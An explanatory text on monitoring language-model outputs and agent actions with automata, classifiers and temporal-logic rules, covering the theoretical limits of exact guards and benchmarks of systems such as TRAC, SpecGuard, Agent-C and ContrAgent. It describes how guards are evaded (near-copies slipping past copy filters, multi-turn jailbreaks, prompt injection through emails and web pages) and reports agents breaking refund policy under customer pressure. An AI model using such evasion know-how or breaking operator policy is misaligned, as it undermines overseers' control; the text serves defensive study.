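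A cascade saves computation but can reduce detection, because the slower second classifier never receives the text that the faster first stage clears. If the first stage forwards 98 per cent of violations and the second catches 97 per cent of those, the system catches about 95 per cent. The K- automaton would make a poor first stage for a classifier meant to find codes in unusual wordings, because it would clear those wordings. Running the two in parallel on the full output is better.

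The two alarms may also need different responses. When the automaton finds a code, the program can replace it immediately, because the path of states shows exactly which characters to remove. A classifier's alarm may concern a whole passage and is often false, so pausing for a second check is usually better than blocking the text immediately. The pause is useful only if the operator holds back enough text, and a judgement about meaning may require a sentence or more instead of three characters.

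## What the form of a text cannot settle

The K- rule stops the harmless phrase "K-12 schools" but lets through "K, then forty-two", which reveals the code. The first mistake is over-blocking, which means stopping text that the rule's author meant to permit. The second is under-blocking, which means letting through text that the author meant to forbid. The automaton applies the written rule correctly in both cases, so more testing of the automaton would not help.

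### Why more patterns are not enough

Better patterns remove some errors. Aho and Corasick's list of words contains "he", and a plain search for those two letters also matches "the" and "when". An engineer can fix this by requiring that no letter comes directly before or after the word. The automaton then has to read one more character before it gives a verdict, because "he" might be the start of "help".

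Correcting other errors introduces new ones. If an engineer extends the K- rule to number words and allows a comma or the word "then" after the "K", the automaton stops "K, then forty-two", but it also stops "vitamin K, forty-two micrograms a day". An exception for "K-12" followed by "schools" lets that harmless phrase through, but it also lets through "see the K-12 schools budget" when file K-12 holds the budget for a group of schools.

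These errors remain because the same text can be harmless in one situation and a leak in another. "K-12 is on the second shelf" could be a reply to a teacher looking for a textbook or to a stranger looking for a secret file. An automaton always gives the same verdict on this text, so its verdict is wrong in one of the two situations. The argument for the monitor's guarantee assumed that M, what the author meant to forbid, is a set of texts. Here M is a set of pairs, each a text and a situation, so no rule about texts alone can match it. A classifier or a person reading only the answer would have the same problem.

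Other rules depend on the text alone but are still too hard for a finite automaton, and some are too hard for any program.

### Counting brackets with finite memory

Suppose the company lets the assistant write notes to itself in round brackets, and a later program removes these notes before anyone reads the answer. Notes may contain other notes, and an unclosed note runs to the end of the text. A code is now forbidden only outside all brackets, so the monitor has to track whether any bracket is still open.

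No DFA can enforce a rule that permits "K-42" only inside brackets if the brackets can nest to any depth, for the same reason that none can check whether brackets match. A DFA with n states can't distinguish all n + 1 texts that consist of 0 to n opening brackets, so it must reach the same state after two of them, with i and j brackets, where i < j. If i closing brackets and "K-42" follow each, the rule forbids the first text, because every bracket is closed, and permits the second, because at least one is still open. The DFA ends in the same state for both, so it misclassifies one of them.

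A depth limit makes the rule regular again. If notes may nest at most ten deep, the automaton needs to track only eleven depths, from 0 to 10. At each depth it also stores how much of a code the visible text ends with (q0 to q3), because removing the note turns "K-(draft)42" into "K-42". With the prohibited state, that makes 4 × 11 + 1 = 45 states. If the automaton treats an eleventh open bracket as a violation, it blocks some harmless text but lets no code through.

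With several kinds of bracket, the automaton must also store the order of the open brackets, because each closing bracket has to match the most recent open one. Two kinds of bracket nested up to ten levels deep give 2,047 possible sequences of open brackets. The engines for JSON and programming languages avoid this growth by keeping a stack.

### Rules that a program can decide

A rule is decidable if some program, given any text, always stops and correctly outputs whether the text breaks the rule. All regular languages are decidable. So are all context-free languages, as Amer and colleagues note. Context-free languages are those that grammars with nested units can describe, such as the set of correctly bracketed texts.

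Programs can check many other rules that no finite automaton can. A program can check that no sentence appears twice by storing every sentence it has read. It can also check that every multiplication in an answer is correct by redoing each one, which would show that "6 × 7 = 41" is wrong. This second rule is about truth, but the program can check it from the text alone.

### Rules that no program can decide

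The company might forbid a coding assistant from writing any program that prints an internal code. The program's text need not contain the code, because the program can compute it. A guard that enforces this rule by reading the text would have to work out what the program will do.

In the 1930s Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. An algorithm that could decide the company's rule would solve that problem. For any program A, we can write a program B that first runs A without printing anything and then prints K-42. B prints the code if and only if A stops, so a correct verdict on B would reveal whether A stops.

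Amer and colleagues prove more generally that any rule that judges programs only by the actions they perform is undecidable, unless it forbids all programs or none. This is a form of Rice's 1953 theorem. Violations are easier to confirm than compliance, because a forbidden program will print a code if it runs for long enough, while a program that has printed none for a year may still print one later.

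Restricting such rules can make them decidable. For example, if a rule forbids only programs that print a code within their first million steps, the guard can run each program for that many steps and check whether it prints the code.

Truth can be undecidable too. A sentence of arithmetic may be about all whole numbers, so a program can't check it by trying every case. If sentences use only addition, there is still a method that can always determine whether they are true. Once multiplication is allowed as well, Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can list exactly the true sentences. It follows that no guard can block every false sentence and pass every true one, because a program could then produce that list by running the guard on each sentence in order and keeping those that passed.

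### When an exact guard exists

In November 2026, Amer and colleagues applied these classical results to language models. In their model, a guard is a program that reads the prompt and the finished output and then blocks or passes the output. A policy is a fixed set of forbidden texts. A guard is exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. If the model can produce every finite text, then:

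- Decidable policies have an exact guard, and undecidable policies have none.
- Under an undecidable policy, a guard can block all forbidden texts only by blocking infinitely many permitted ones too, and it can pass all permitted texts only by passing infinitely many forbidden ones too.

If the policy is decidable, the program that decides it is an exact guard. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists, and take any text w. A program can try every combination of prompt and random choices until the model produces w. The search always ends, because the model can produce every text. The guard's verdict on w for that prompt then shows whether w is forbidden, so the policy is decidable.

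The second part follows because every guard makes infinitely many errors under an undecidable policy. If a guard made only finitely many, a program could store the corrections in a table, look there first and otherwise follow the guard. The program would always be right, so the policy would be decidable. A guard that never passes a forbidden text must therefore block infinitely many permitted texts.

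The proof doesn't depend on how the guard works, so using a more capable language model as the guard doesn't help. Randomness doesn't help either, because under an undecidable policy every randomised guard is wrong about some output with a probability of at least one half. Building the restriction into the model has a similar limit, since a model that writes only true sentences of arithmetic must leave out infinitely many true ones.

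The K- rule is decidable, so it has an exact guard. But Amer and colleagues prove that, even for this rule, no algorithm can tell from an arbitrary guard's program whether it blocks every text that contains a code. An engineer can check the K- monitor completely only because it is a finite automaton, which is a good reason to use one even when a more powerful program could enforce the same rule.

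### Stopping an action or judging a text

The company can't always tell from a program's text whether it will print a code, but it can watch the program run. The K- automaton can read the characters as the program prints them and stop the program before the second digit, without having to predict anything.

Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can exactly enforce any list of forbidden actions if it can observe and stop every action. They therefore favour controlling an AI agent's actions over judging in advance the text that requests them.

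Monitoring actions doesn't help if sending the text is itself the violation. Suppose a company's assistant may send emails, but not emails that contain a program that prints a certain code. The action "send" is the same for every email, so the monitor has to check the text before it allows the action, and whether an arbitrary program prints the code is undecidable. If the recipient runs the program on a computer that the company controls, a second monitor can stop the printing there. If the text does harm as soon as someone reads it, there is no later action to stop.

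### What the theorems leave open

Real models have a maximum output length, so they can't produce every finite text. With a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are nearly 10^5398 full-length token sequences. This number is finite, so a program with a complete list of the forbidden texts would be an exact guard. Nobody could store such a list, and for an undecidable policy no algorithm can produce the right guard from the length limit alone. But Amer and colleagues point out that a particular system with limited output may have a practical exact guard.

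A guard that errs on infinitely many texts can still err very rarely in use. Suppose a finite set of texts covers 99.9 per cent of what a model writes. A guard that passes only the permitted texts in this set never lets a violation through, and it wrongly blocks at most 0.1 per cent of outputs. Such a guard exists for every policy, but no general method can find it when the policy is undecidable.

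A low average error doesn't protect against someone who looks for the errors. If an attacker makes a share α of all requests, succeeds with probability σ and causes a loss of at least λ with each success, the expected loss per request is at least α × σ × λ. If the attacker makes one request in 1,000, succeeds 20 per cent of the time and causes a loss of at least $100,000 with each success, the expected loss is at least $20 per request, however accurate the guard is on ordinary text.

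Amer and colleagues therefore recommend that a rule about meaning state a tolerated error rate for a given kind of use and attacker. They also warn against treating over-blocking as the safe kind of error, because a blocked text might contain a warning or a remedy that someone needs. They give no evidence that a filter has done such harm, but the possibility is a good reason to review what a monitor blocks as well as what it lets through.

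### When meaning depends on the reader

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes semantic constraints, which concern what a text means, from syntactic constraints, which concern patterns in the text. The K- rule is a syntactic constraint. Whether an answer obeys "Reveal no code", a semantic constraint, depends partly on what the reader already knows.

A policy may forbid any text that its reader can turn back into forbidden content. A guard that sees only the output can't tell which conversions the reader knows. If the model can carry out any reversible conversion that a user describes, such a policy provably must either permit everything or forbid everything. If it permitted some texts and forbade others, some reversible conversion would turn a forbidden text into a permitted one. A reader who knew the conversion could undo it, so the policy should have forbidden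 the permitted text too.

This result holds even for outputs of limited length, for which Amer and colleagues say exact guards exist. The two results don't conflict, because Amer and colleagues' policy is a fixed set of texts, whereas the other policy changes with the reader.

The standard is so strict that even "Hello" would count as forbidden if a reader might have agreed beforehand that it stands for K-42. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that models make mistakes when they convert text, and that attackers often don't know which outputs a guard permits. Most people who read the output of a company's assistant have no private code, so we can infer little from the theorem about how often secrets leak. But it does rule out guaranteeing secrecy by inspecting the output alone.

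Several harmless answers can also add up to a forbidden one. If one answer reveals the first digit of a two-digit code and another reveals the second, neither contains the code, but a reader who has both knows it. A monitor could keep its state between conversations, but the reader may have learned a digit elsewhere. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat this as a computer security problem and use measures such as access controls. For the company, this could mean removing the codes from the files before the assistant reads them. The assistant might still guess a code, but it could no longer find one in the files.

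Even when an exact guard exists, it may be too slow to use. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows this using assumptions from cryptography. It proves that for every language model there is another that runs about as fast and produces outputs that are harmful by some standard, but that no efficient filter can distinguish from the first model's outputs. A separate theorem covers filters that read prompts and run much faster than the model they protect.

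Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model can't make it safe, but their theorems support only the narrower claim that some models exist for which such filters fail. In the theorem about outputs, they also choose the standard of harm to suit the model. They concede that the models they construct may behave in contrived ways, but reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. They also note that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise, as with a printed code.

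### Filters against verbatim copying

A filter against copied text can apply its written rule correctly and still fall far short of the rule's purpose. Language models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, which may expose private information or infringe copyright. GitHub's coding assistant Copilot therefore offered an option to block suggestions that matched public code for about 150 characters or more.

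*Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) introduces a similar filter called MemFree, which masks any token that would complete a run of n tokens from the training data. A finite list of such runs is a regular language, so a very large automaton could enforce the same rule. MemFree instead uses a Bloom filter, a compact table that never misses a listed run but occasionally flags one that isn't listed. In the main experiments, the list contained every run of ten tokens that occurred at least ten times in an 825-gigabyte collection of text.

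MemFree reliably blocked the runs of tokens on its list, but the models still produced near-copies by changing the spelling, punctuation or spacing, or by using a synonym. After copying nine tokens, a model could pass the filter by changing one token and then resume copying. Copilot's filter also let near-copies through, sometimes in response to prompts that were not designed to defeat it.

In tests without any filter, Ippolito and colleagues found up to twice as many approximate copies as exact ones. They counted an output as an approximate copy if its BLEU score, which measures shared word sequences, was above 0.75. They caution that a human judge might count more or fewer.

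A short run length n catches more copying but also blocks common phrases. *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024) tested the MemFree filter with runs of 6, 12 and 24 tokens. At 24, the model stayed almost as useful as without the filter, but the filter prevented less copying. Near-duplicates and passages with a similar meaning got through at all three lengths.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, measured how much copying an exact comparison misses. They gave models the beginning of a passage from the models' training data and calculated a lower bound on the probability that the continuation would be a close copy. A passage counted as extractable if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent. For OLMo 2 32B and Wikipedia text, 1.42 per cent of passages were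 extractable word for word, and 2.57 per cent when close copies counted too. For some passages, the probability of an exact copy was zero while that of a close copy was over 85 per cent.

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10¹² texts differ from a given 50-token passage by at most two substitutions. An automaton can still recognise all of them. If the start of the passage is known, it needs only about 150 states to track the position in the passage and the number of substitutions so far. It is harder to decide how many changes turn a copy into a new text. A paraphrase can change nearly every word and keep the meaning, but changing a single digit gives a different phone number.

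Definitions based on shared runs cause similar trouble when developers remove text from the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) removed every passage that a model had completed word for word, then trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of them. Near-duplicates and shorter fragments had stayed in the data, and some passages were simple patterns that any good model could continue. A stricter filter that also removed partial matches left about 1 per cent. They found no single run length that reliably defined whether a text was in the data.

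*Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes BloomScrub, a program that combines an exact rule with a more flexible repair. It searches a finished answer for long quotations from a protected collection and asks a language model to rewrite them. It repeats this several times and can refuse to answer if a long quotation remains. In a test with New York Times articles, 10.9 per cent of answers still contained a quotation of more than 50 characters after rewriting. With refusals switched on, none did, and the average relevance score was 2.6 out of 5 instead of 2.9.

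Many of the long quotations that survived rewriting contained names. One of these names, "the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints", is 62 characters long, so any article that uses it exceeds a 50-character limit. The rewriting model could keep such a name when it had no good alternative, but the final check treats it like any other quotation. Zhang and colleagues consider this over-blocking minor in practice. They also say that no method yet guarantees protection against paraphrased copying.

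### The names that stopped ChatGPT

In late 2024, users discovered that certain names made ChatGPT end a conversation with an error message. Willison (2024) lists six: David Mayer, Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a hard-coded filter stopped the model's output before it reached the user.

Journalists at 404 Media found that the names they tested triggered the error anywhere in a conversation, and that indirect requests for a name failed too. Checking the output has the advantage that it works however the request is worded, as long as the answer contains the name. But the block applied only to the ChatGPT apps. Willison points out that the interface for developers was unaffected, so the same names could still reach readers through other products.

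TechSpot traces one block to 2023, when Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, threatened to sue OpenAI because ChatGPT had falsely claimed that he had been in prison for bribery. He had been the whistleblower in the case. OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements and did so by blocking his name.

This replaced a rule about truth with a rule about a string of characters. A finite automaton can enforce the new rule exactly, but it blocks every true sentence that names Hood and every sentence that names another Brian Hood. It also permits the false claim if the sentence calls him a mayor instead of naming him. The difficulty is that the filter reads only the text, while the answer to whether someone has been in prison is in public records. That question is simple, and the difficulty has nothing to do with undecidability.

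A name may also belong to many people, and blocking it affects all of them. The Independent's *ChatGPT is refusing to say five things* reports that OpenAI treated the block on "David Mayer" as a glitch and fixed it, while other names still caused errors. When Entrepreneur then asked ChatGPT about David Mayer, it replied that the name was relatively common and could refer to several people.

The reasons OpenAI blocked some of the other names are less certain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names* dismisses much of the reporting on them as speculation. It says hard-coding names may be the cheapest way to avoid legal threats, but is neither scalable nor sensible. A list of six names is easy to maintain, but a company that added a name after every complaint would soon block a large number of harmless answers.

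### When a narrow rule is enough

A rule about form can be exactly right when the form itself causes the harm. Suppose that another program reads the assistant's answers and opens any file whose code appears as "K-" and two digits. It opens file K-12 when it reads "K-12 schools", whatever the writer meant, but opens nothing when it reads "K, then forty-two". The company then wants to forbid exactly the texts that contain the pattern, so the K- rule blocks neither too much nor too little. PackMonitor's list of package names works for the same reason, because the installer acts on the exact characters of a name.

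A narrow rule can also be worth enforcing if it covers the worst part of a larger problem. Zhang and colleagues argue that long word-for-word quotations carry the greatest legal risk, so a guarantee against them is useful even though paraphrases remain possible. Ippolito and colleagues criticize exact matching but keep it as a quick test for obvious copying.

The operator must then limit its promises to what the rule covers. A program can enforce "no answer contains a quotation of more than 50 characters from these articles", but not "no answer infringes copyright". The operator must also be able to tolerate the false alarms. A company that makes machine parts may never notice that its assistant can't write "K-12 schools", but a publisher of schoolbooks would need a different rule or different file codes.

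## Automata that read events instead of tokens

A shop might tell its assistant not to ship an order before payment is confirmed. A pattern such as K-[0-9][0-9] can't express this rule, because people can word a confirmation in many ways, and it may come long before the shipment. The rule becomes simple to express once a labeller, a component that turns raw text or actions into named events, has marked where the payment and the shipment occur. The automaton then reads these events instead of characters or tokens. The labeller can be a set of text patterns, a trained classifier, another language model, or a few lines of code that read the name of a command.

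### One rule as a formula, an automaton and a trace

Let "paid" mean that payment is confirmed at the current step, and "ship" that the order goes out. In temporal logic the rule is

(¬ship U paid) ∨ G ¬ship

The formula requires that either payment is confirmed and nothing ships before then, or nothing ever ships. Without the second condition, every conversation would have to include a payment, so one in which a customer only asked about opening hours would break the rule.

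At each step the labeller reports which of the two facts hold, so the automaton has four possible input symbols.

| Current state | Neither | Paid | Ship | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid | Unpaid | Paid | Prohibited | Paid |
| Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |

The formula allows payment and shipment in the same step. A shop can require payment to be confirmed in an earlier step by replacing "paid" with "paid ∧ ¬ship".

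| Step | What happens | Labels | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer orders a lamp | none | Unpaid |
| 2 | The assistant charges the card and the bank declines | none | Unpaid |
| 3 | The customer writes "I've paid now" | none | Unpaid |
| 4 | The assistant orders the shipment | ship | Prohibited |

The monitor can block the shipment if it reads the fourth action before that action takes effect. Its verdict depends on step 3, where the labeller must distinguish a customer's claim of payment from a bank's confirmation. If the labeller outputs "paid" at that step, the automaton permits the shipment.

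Unlike the K- monitor, this one can reach the verdict "satisfied", because no event after a confirmed payment can break the rule. The rule may be looser than the shop intended, since one payment permits any number of shipments. If one conversation covers several orders, the shop needs a copy of the automaton for each order, and the labeller must attach an order number to every event.

### Language models as labellers and as judges

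Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, describe TRAC, a system that separates labelling from checking. After each step, the labeller reads the history and returns the facts that now hold. The monitor then rewrites the formula to state what the remaining steps must satisfy. For the shipping rule, a step with neither a payment nor a shipment leaves the formula unchanged, a payment turns it into "true", and an unpaid shipment turns it into "false". These three formulas correspond to the automaton's three states.

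Rewriting lets an operator add or remove a rule without rebuilding an automaton. It also leaves a readable formula that shows what the agent still has to do. In rare cases, rewriting fails to simplify a formula that no continuation can satisfy, so TRAC remains undecided where an exact automaton would report a violation.

Many developers instead give a language model the log and the rules and ask it to find the violations. Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs from three simulated environments, in which agents delivered packages by truck, cooked a meal or carried out a science task with a thermometer. Some of the models acting as judges received only the log and the rules in English, some also received examples, and some received the correct labels for every step as well. TRAC used the same models only to label the steps.

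Across 40 runs, TRAC had the highest F1 scores. Even with a small model as labeller, it did better than the largest models as judges. Giving the judges correct labels didn't reliably improve their results, which suggests that they had trouble with the order of events as well as recognising them.

The correct answers in this test came from running TRAC's own monitor on error-free labels. TRAC could therefore lose points only through labelling errors, whereas a judge could also lose points if a formula differed slightly from the English rule. The table gives the share of correct labels.

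| Labeller | Trucks | Cooking | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 77% | 87% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78% | 99% | 99% |

In the truck environment, more than one label in five was wrong, and larger models were hardly better than the smallest. TRAC still did well there, probably because many wrong labels don't change the state of any rule.

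A second experiment removed the labelling problem. The models read artificial logs with lines such as "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer", and had to decide whether event A had occurred and event B had followed at some later step. Half the logs satisfied the rule, so guessing would score 50 per cent. As the gap between A and B grew from 1 step to 1,000, the smaller models began to lose accuracy at about 10 steps and then fell almost to 50 per cent. Frontier models stayed accurate on this rule, but their accuracy also fell with distance on a more complex rule that allowed 16 different sequences of events.

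Accuracy also fell when the models had to check up to 20 rules at once, and when each step described more objects. Again, accuracy fell for the smaller models on the simple rule and for the frontier models on the complex one. Rewording the rules more precisely, or adding the formula, did not reliably improve accuracy. Newer models may handle longer logs, but a three-state automaton checks the simple rule without error at any distance.

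### Predicting violations

A monitor can block a forbidden action, but an agent can also break some rules by failing to act. One of the cooking rules lets the agent take a knife only if it will cut something within the next four steps. A violation is certain only after those four steps have passed without a cut.

TRAC's predictive version lets the model continue several times from the current point, labels each continuation and counts how many break a rule. In the tests it looked three steps ahead. When the estimated risk passed a threshold, it intervened in one of three ways:

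- It drew five candidate actions and chose the one with the fewest predicted violations.
- It put the remaining formula into plain language and added it to the prompt.
- It took the next action from a copy of the model whose prompt mentioned only the rules and not the task.

For every combination of model and environment, at least one of these methods reduced violations, and the agents did about as well on their tasks as before. An operator has to test which method works for a given agent. Prediction also takes more computing time, since five samples of three steps each add fifteen steps for every real one. Because the forecast is a statistical estimate, these methods don't provide the guarantee that blocking does.

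### Rules for dialogue

Someone who wants dangerous instructions may spread the request over several messages that each look harmless. *SpecGuard* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks conversations for such attacks with ten small automata. Each automaton takes one step per exchange, meaning a user's message and the reply.

The labeller can report 15 facts: six about the message, seven about the reply and two about the earlier conversation. For example, it can report that the user pursues a harmful objective, that the user asks the model to continue, or that the reply contains procedural detail. It does not report verdicts such as "unsafe". It finds the facts with 52 deterministic text matchers for English and Chinese.

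Four rules concern a single exchange and six concern two consecutive ones. One of the six forbids a harmful objective in one exchange followed, in the next, by a request to continue and a detailed answer. Its automaton has three states:

| Current state | Next exchange | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | states a harmful objective | Objective stated |
| Watching | anything else | Watching |
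| Objective stated | request to continue, with a detailed answer | Prohibited |
| Objective stated | no such answer, but a harmful objective | Objective stated |
| Objective stated | anything else | Watching |
| Prohibited | anything | Prohibited |

The fourth row matters for the same reason as the "K" column in the K- table.

A user could escape this rule by changing the subject for one exchange. To catch longer digressions, the labeller also reports whether the conversation has returned to an earlier objective. This moves some of the memory into the labeller, and the proofs about the automata don't cover the labeller.

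Li and colleagues tested the system on 10,075 conversations and compared it with four open classifiers:

| Test set | Harmful conversations caught | Harmless conversations stopped | F1 | Best F1 of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDialBench, Chinese | 98.4% | 2.8% | 0.981 | 0.759 |
| SafeDialBench, English | 96.9% | 10.7% | 0.942 | 0.652 |
| SafeMTData | 90.7% | 3.6% | 0.939 | 0.717 |

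The classifiers judged each exchange separately, so they could not detect an attack that developed over several. This explains only part of SpecGuard's advantage. Its four single-exchange rules alone reached F1 scores of 0.975, 0.899 and 0.877, so most of the advantage came from the matchers and how the rules combined the matchers' facts. The six rules about consecutive exchanges caught 381 more harmful conversations and raised 20 more false alarms.

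The program took about 14 milliseconds per exchange on an ordinary processor. The user waits longer than that, because the program holds back each reply until it is complete and the automata have processed it. As with the K- rule, an attacker who has read the matchers can look for wordings they miss. Li and colleagues acknowledge that publishing the rules could help people evade them, but argue that defenders gain more.

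### Rules for tool calls

Labelling is much easier when the assistant acts through tool calls. A tool call is a structured command to another program, with a name such as ship_order and arguments such as the order number. A labeller can recognise "ship" by checking whether the name is the string ship_order.

An automaton with finitely many states can't remember an unlimited number of call arguments, such as order numbers. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore presents a system, Agent-C, that stores the full history of calls instead of using an automaton. Before each new call, Agent-C uses a solver, a program that tests whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, to check whether the history could still be continued in a permitted way. If not, Agent-C rejects the call and the model has to draft another.

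One Agent-C rule lets an agent open an order only after it has looked up the customer, the lookup has succeeded, and the order belongs to that customer. Agent-C checks ownership in the shop's records instead of inferring it from the conversation. Another rule allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card. When a test customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the original card, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to issue it, although its instructions contained the policy, and Agent-C blocked the refund.

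Kamath and colleagues tested agents on 115 customer service tasks for a shop. The last two columns count only tasks that the agent completed without breaking the policy.

| Model | Followed policy, unguarded | Followed policy, Agent-C | Completed, unguarded | Completed, Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
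| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |

The construction guarantees the 100 per cent, so the rise in completed tasks is more informative. It probably occurs because an agent can try again after a rejected call, whereas an unguarded agent has already broken the policy. In 17 further shop tasks, simulated customers tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 29 per cent of them without Agent-C and in none with it.

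Across shop and airline tasks, Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per task with Agent-C, compared with 333 without it. On the airline tasks, the model completed fewer tasks within the policy with Agent-C (35.8 per cent) than with an earlier rule system called AgentSpec (38.7 per cent), but about one run in five with AgentSpec broke the policy.

In *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026) describe ContrAgent, a system that keeps its automata finite by storing numbers outside them. A counter records how many transfers an agent has made, and the automaton reads only whether that number is still within the limit. ContrAgent grew out of software from Sponsio Labs, where two of the three authors work.

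Each of its rules is a contract made up of an assumption and a guarantee. The assumption describes what the agent's surroundings must provide, such as valid authorisation data from a policy service. The guarantee describes what the agent must then do, such as keep refunds within the authorised limit. If the service sends invalid data, the log records a failed assumption rather than a fault by the agent.

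One ContrAgent contract has the same form as the shipping rule, but it requires a policy check before a refund instead of a payment before a shipment. If the agent tries to issue the refund too early, ContrAgent rejects the call and tells the agent to call the policy check first. A monitor that checks each call separately would miss this violation, because both calls are allowed when made in the right order.

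On SOPBench, a test of customer service procedures in seven fields, Xiao and colleagues compared four arrangements with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent:

| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.14 s |

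The prompt and the second model prevented most violations, but they also stopped many permitted tasks, especially when procedures were long. When a task had ten or more rules, the agent with the rules in its prompt completed only 18 per cent of the permitted tasks, while ContrAgent's agent completed them all. With a weaker model, the prompt blocked only 45 per cent of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still blocked 98 per cent. But the weaker model completed fewer permitted tasks under ContrAgent, 68 per cent instead of 90.

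### What wrong labels do to the guarantee

A monitor that reads events needs one more assumption than the K- monitor, namely that its labels are correct. Alamdari and colleagues include this assumption in their theorem. They prove that if the labeller is perfect, no continuation can repair a trace that TRAC reports as violated. The proofs for SpecGuard likewise cover only the steps after the labeller has produced its facts.

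Small error rates add up over a conversation. If each label is correct with probability a, and errors are independent, all n labels are correct with probability aⁿ.

| Accuracy per label | All 20 labels correct | All 100 labels correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 98% | 67% | 13% |
| 78% | 0.7% | almost 0% |

Ten steps with two facts each need 20 labels. Errors are rarely independent, because a labeller that misreads a phrase once will probably misread it again. If labels are 98 per cent accurate, the chance that all 20 are correct could range from 60 per cent, if no conversation has more than one error, to 98 per cent, if all the errors fall in the same few conversations.

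A wrong label doesn't always produce a wrong verdict. In the shipping example, a missed "paid" or an invented "ship" can only cause a false alarm, while a missed "ship" can let a violation through. An invented "paid" is worse, because the automaton never leaves the state "Paid" and the monitor can't flag an unpaid shipment for the rest of the conversation. If the labeller has an independent 2 per cent chance of inventing a payment at each step, the chance that it invents at least one within 20 steps is 33 per cent. A dishonest customer can raise that chance by pasting in a fake bank confirmation.

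The operator should therefore measure the error rate of each label separately, instead of relying on an average. A violation can get past the monitor only if at least one label is wrong, so

P(missed violation) ≤ e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

where eᵢ is the probability that label i is wrong. This bound needs no assumption of independence. But the error rates come from samples, with the same limits as a classifier's.

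It is safer not to infer important events from prose. If "paid" comes from the payment system's record, nothing the customer writes can trigger it. The labels then depend on the payment system and on the software that reports the calls. Xiao and colleagues state that their system relies on this reporting being accurate.

### What correct labels leave open

The rules may be incomplete even when the labels are certain. When Xiao and colleagues replayed 5,435 recorded runs in which agents had broken SOPBench procedures, their contracts caught 75.1 per cent. Replacing the most influential label with the true value raised this only to 75.4 per cent. Nearly all the misses were violations that no contract covered.

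A call can also be harmful in ways that its name and arguments don't show. Attackers sometimes hide instructions in an email or web page that an agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. To stop such attacks, ContrAgent blocked calls whose target, such as an address to send something to, had first appeared in text returned by a tool. It made an exception for a list of targets that belonged to the task. The list came partly from the benchmark's own solutions, so a company would have to supply its own. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 47.7 to 11.1 per cent, and each check took 0.16 milliseconds.

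Of the attacks that still succeeded across all the models tested, 82 per cent involved no harmful tool call. Some only distracted the agent from its task, and others made it write something in its reply. The remaining 18 per cent led to calls whose arguments were all legitimate values, such as a real recipient who should not have received anything in that situation.

Free text and code are particularly hard arguments to judge. The body of an email is free text, so a rule about its contents raises all the problems of meaning again. If a tool runs arbitrary code, that code can ship an order without any call named ship_order. Since a monitor can stop only the actions it observes, the operator has to remove such a tool or watch the actions of the code it runs.

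When several agents work at once, the order of events can be uncertain. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of one agent that tests a software change and another that decides whether to adopt it. The tester reports a pass, then finds and reports a failure, but the second report has not arrived when the other agent decides. A central log sorted by sending time would show the failure before the decision, although the deciding agent could not have known about it.

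Bollig's monitors evaluate a rule only on events that the deciding agent has learned of, directly or through other agents. Each agent counts how many events of every other agent it has learned of and includes these counts in its messages. A computer-checked proof shows that the monitors' verdicts agree with the definition of the rule. An agent may still adopt faulty software, for example, because the rule can require only that the agent knows of no failure. A shop has the same problem if its payment service reports cancellations late.

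### Who writes the rules

Someone still has to turn the shop's sentence about payment into a formula. Alamdari and colleagues wrote the formulas for two of their three environments by hand. In Kamath and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the policy text. With these rules, an agent based on Qwen3-8B followed the policy in every shop task and completed 42.11 per cent of the tasks, and both results were the same with handwritten rules. Claude tended to add extra checks, though, so equal scores on 115 tasks don't prove that the two sets of rules would always agree.

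Xiao and colleagues limit what the model can get wrong and then check the result:

1. A language model turns each sentence into a formula with blanks in place of the events.
2. An ordinary program fills the blanks from a fixed list of tests, such as whether the agent calls a certain tool.
3. The system translates the formula back into plain language, and a person reviews it.
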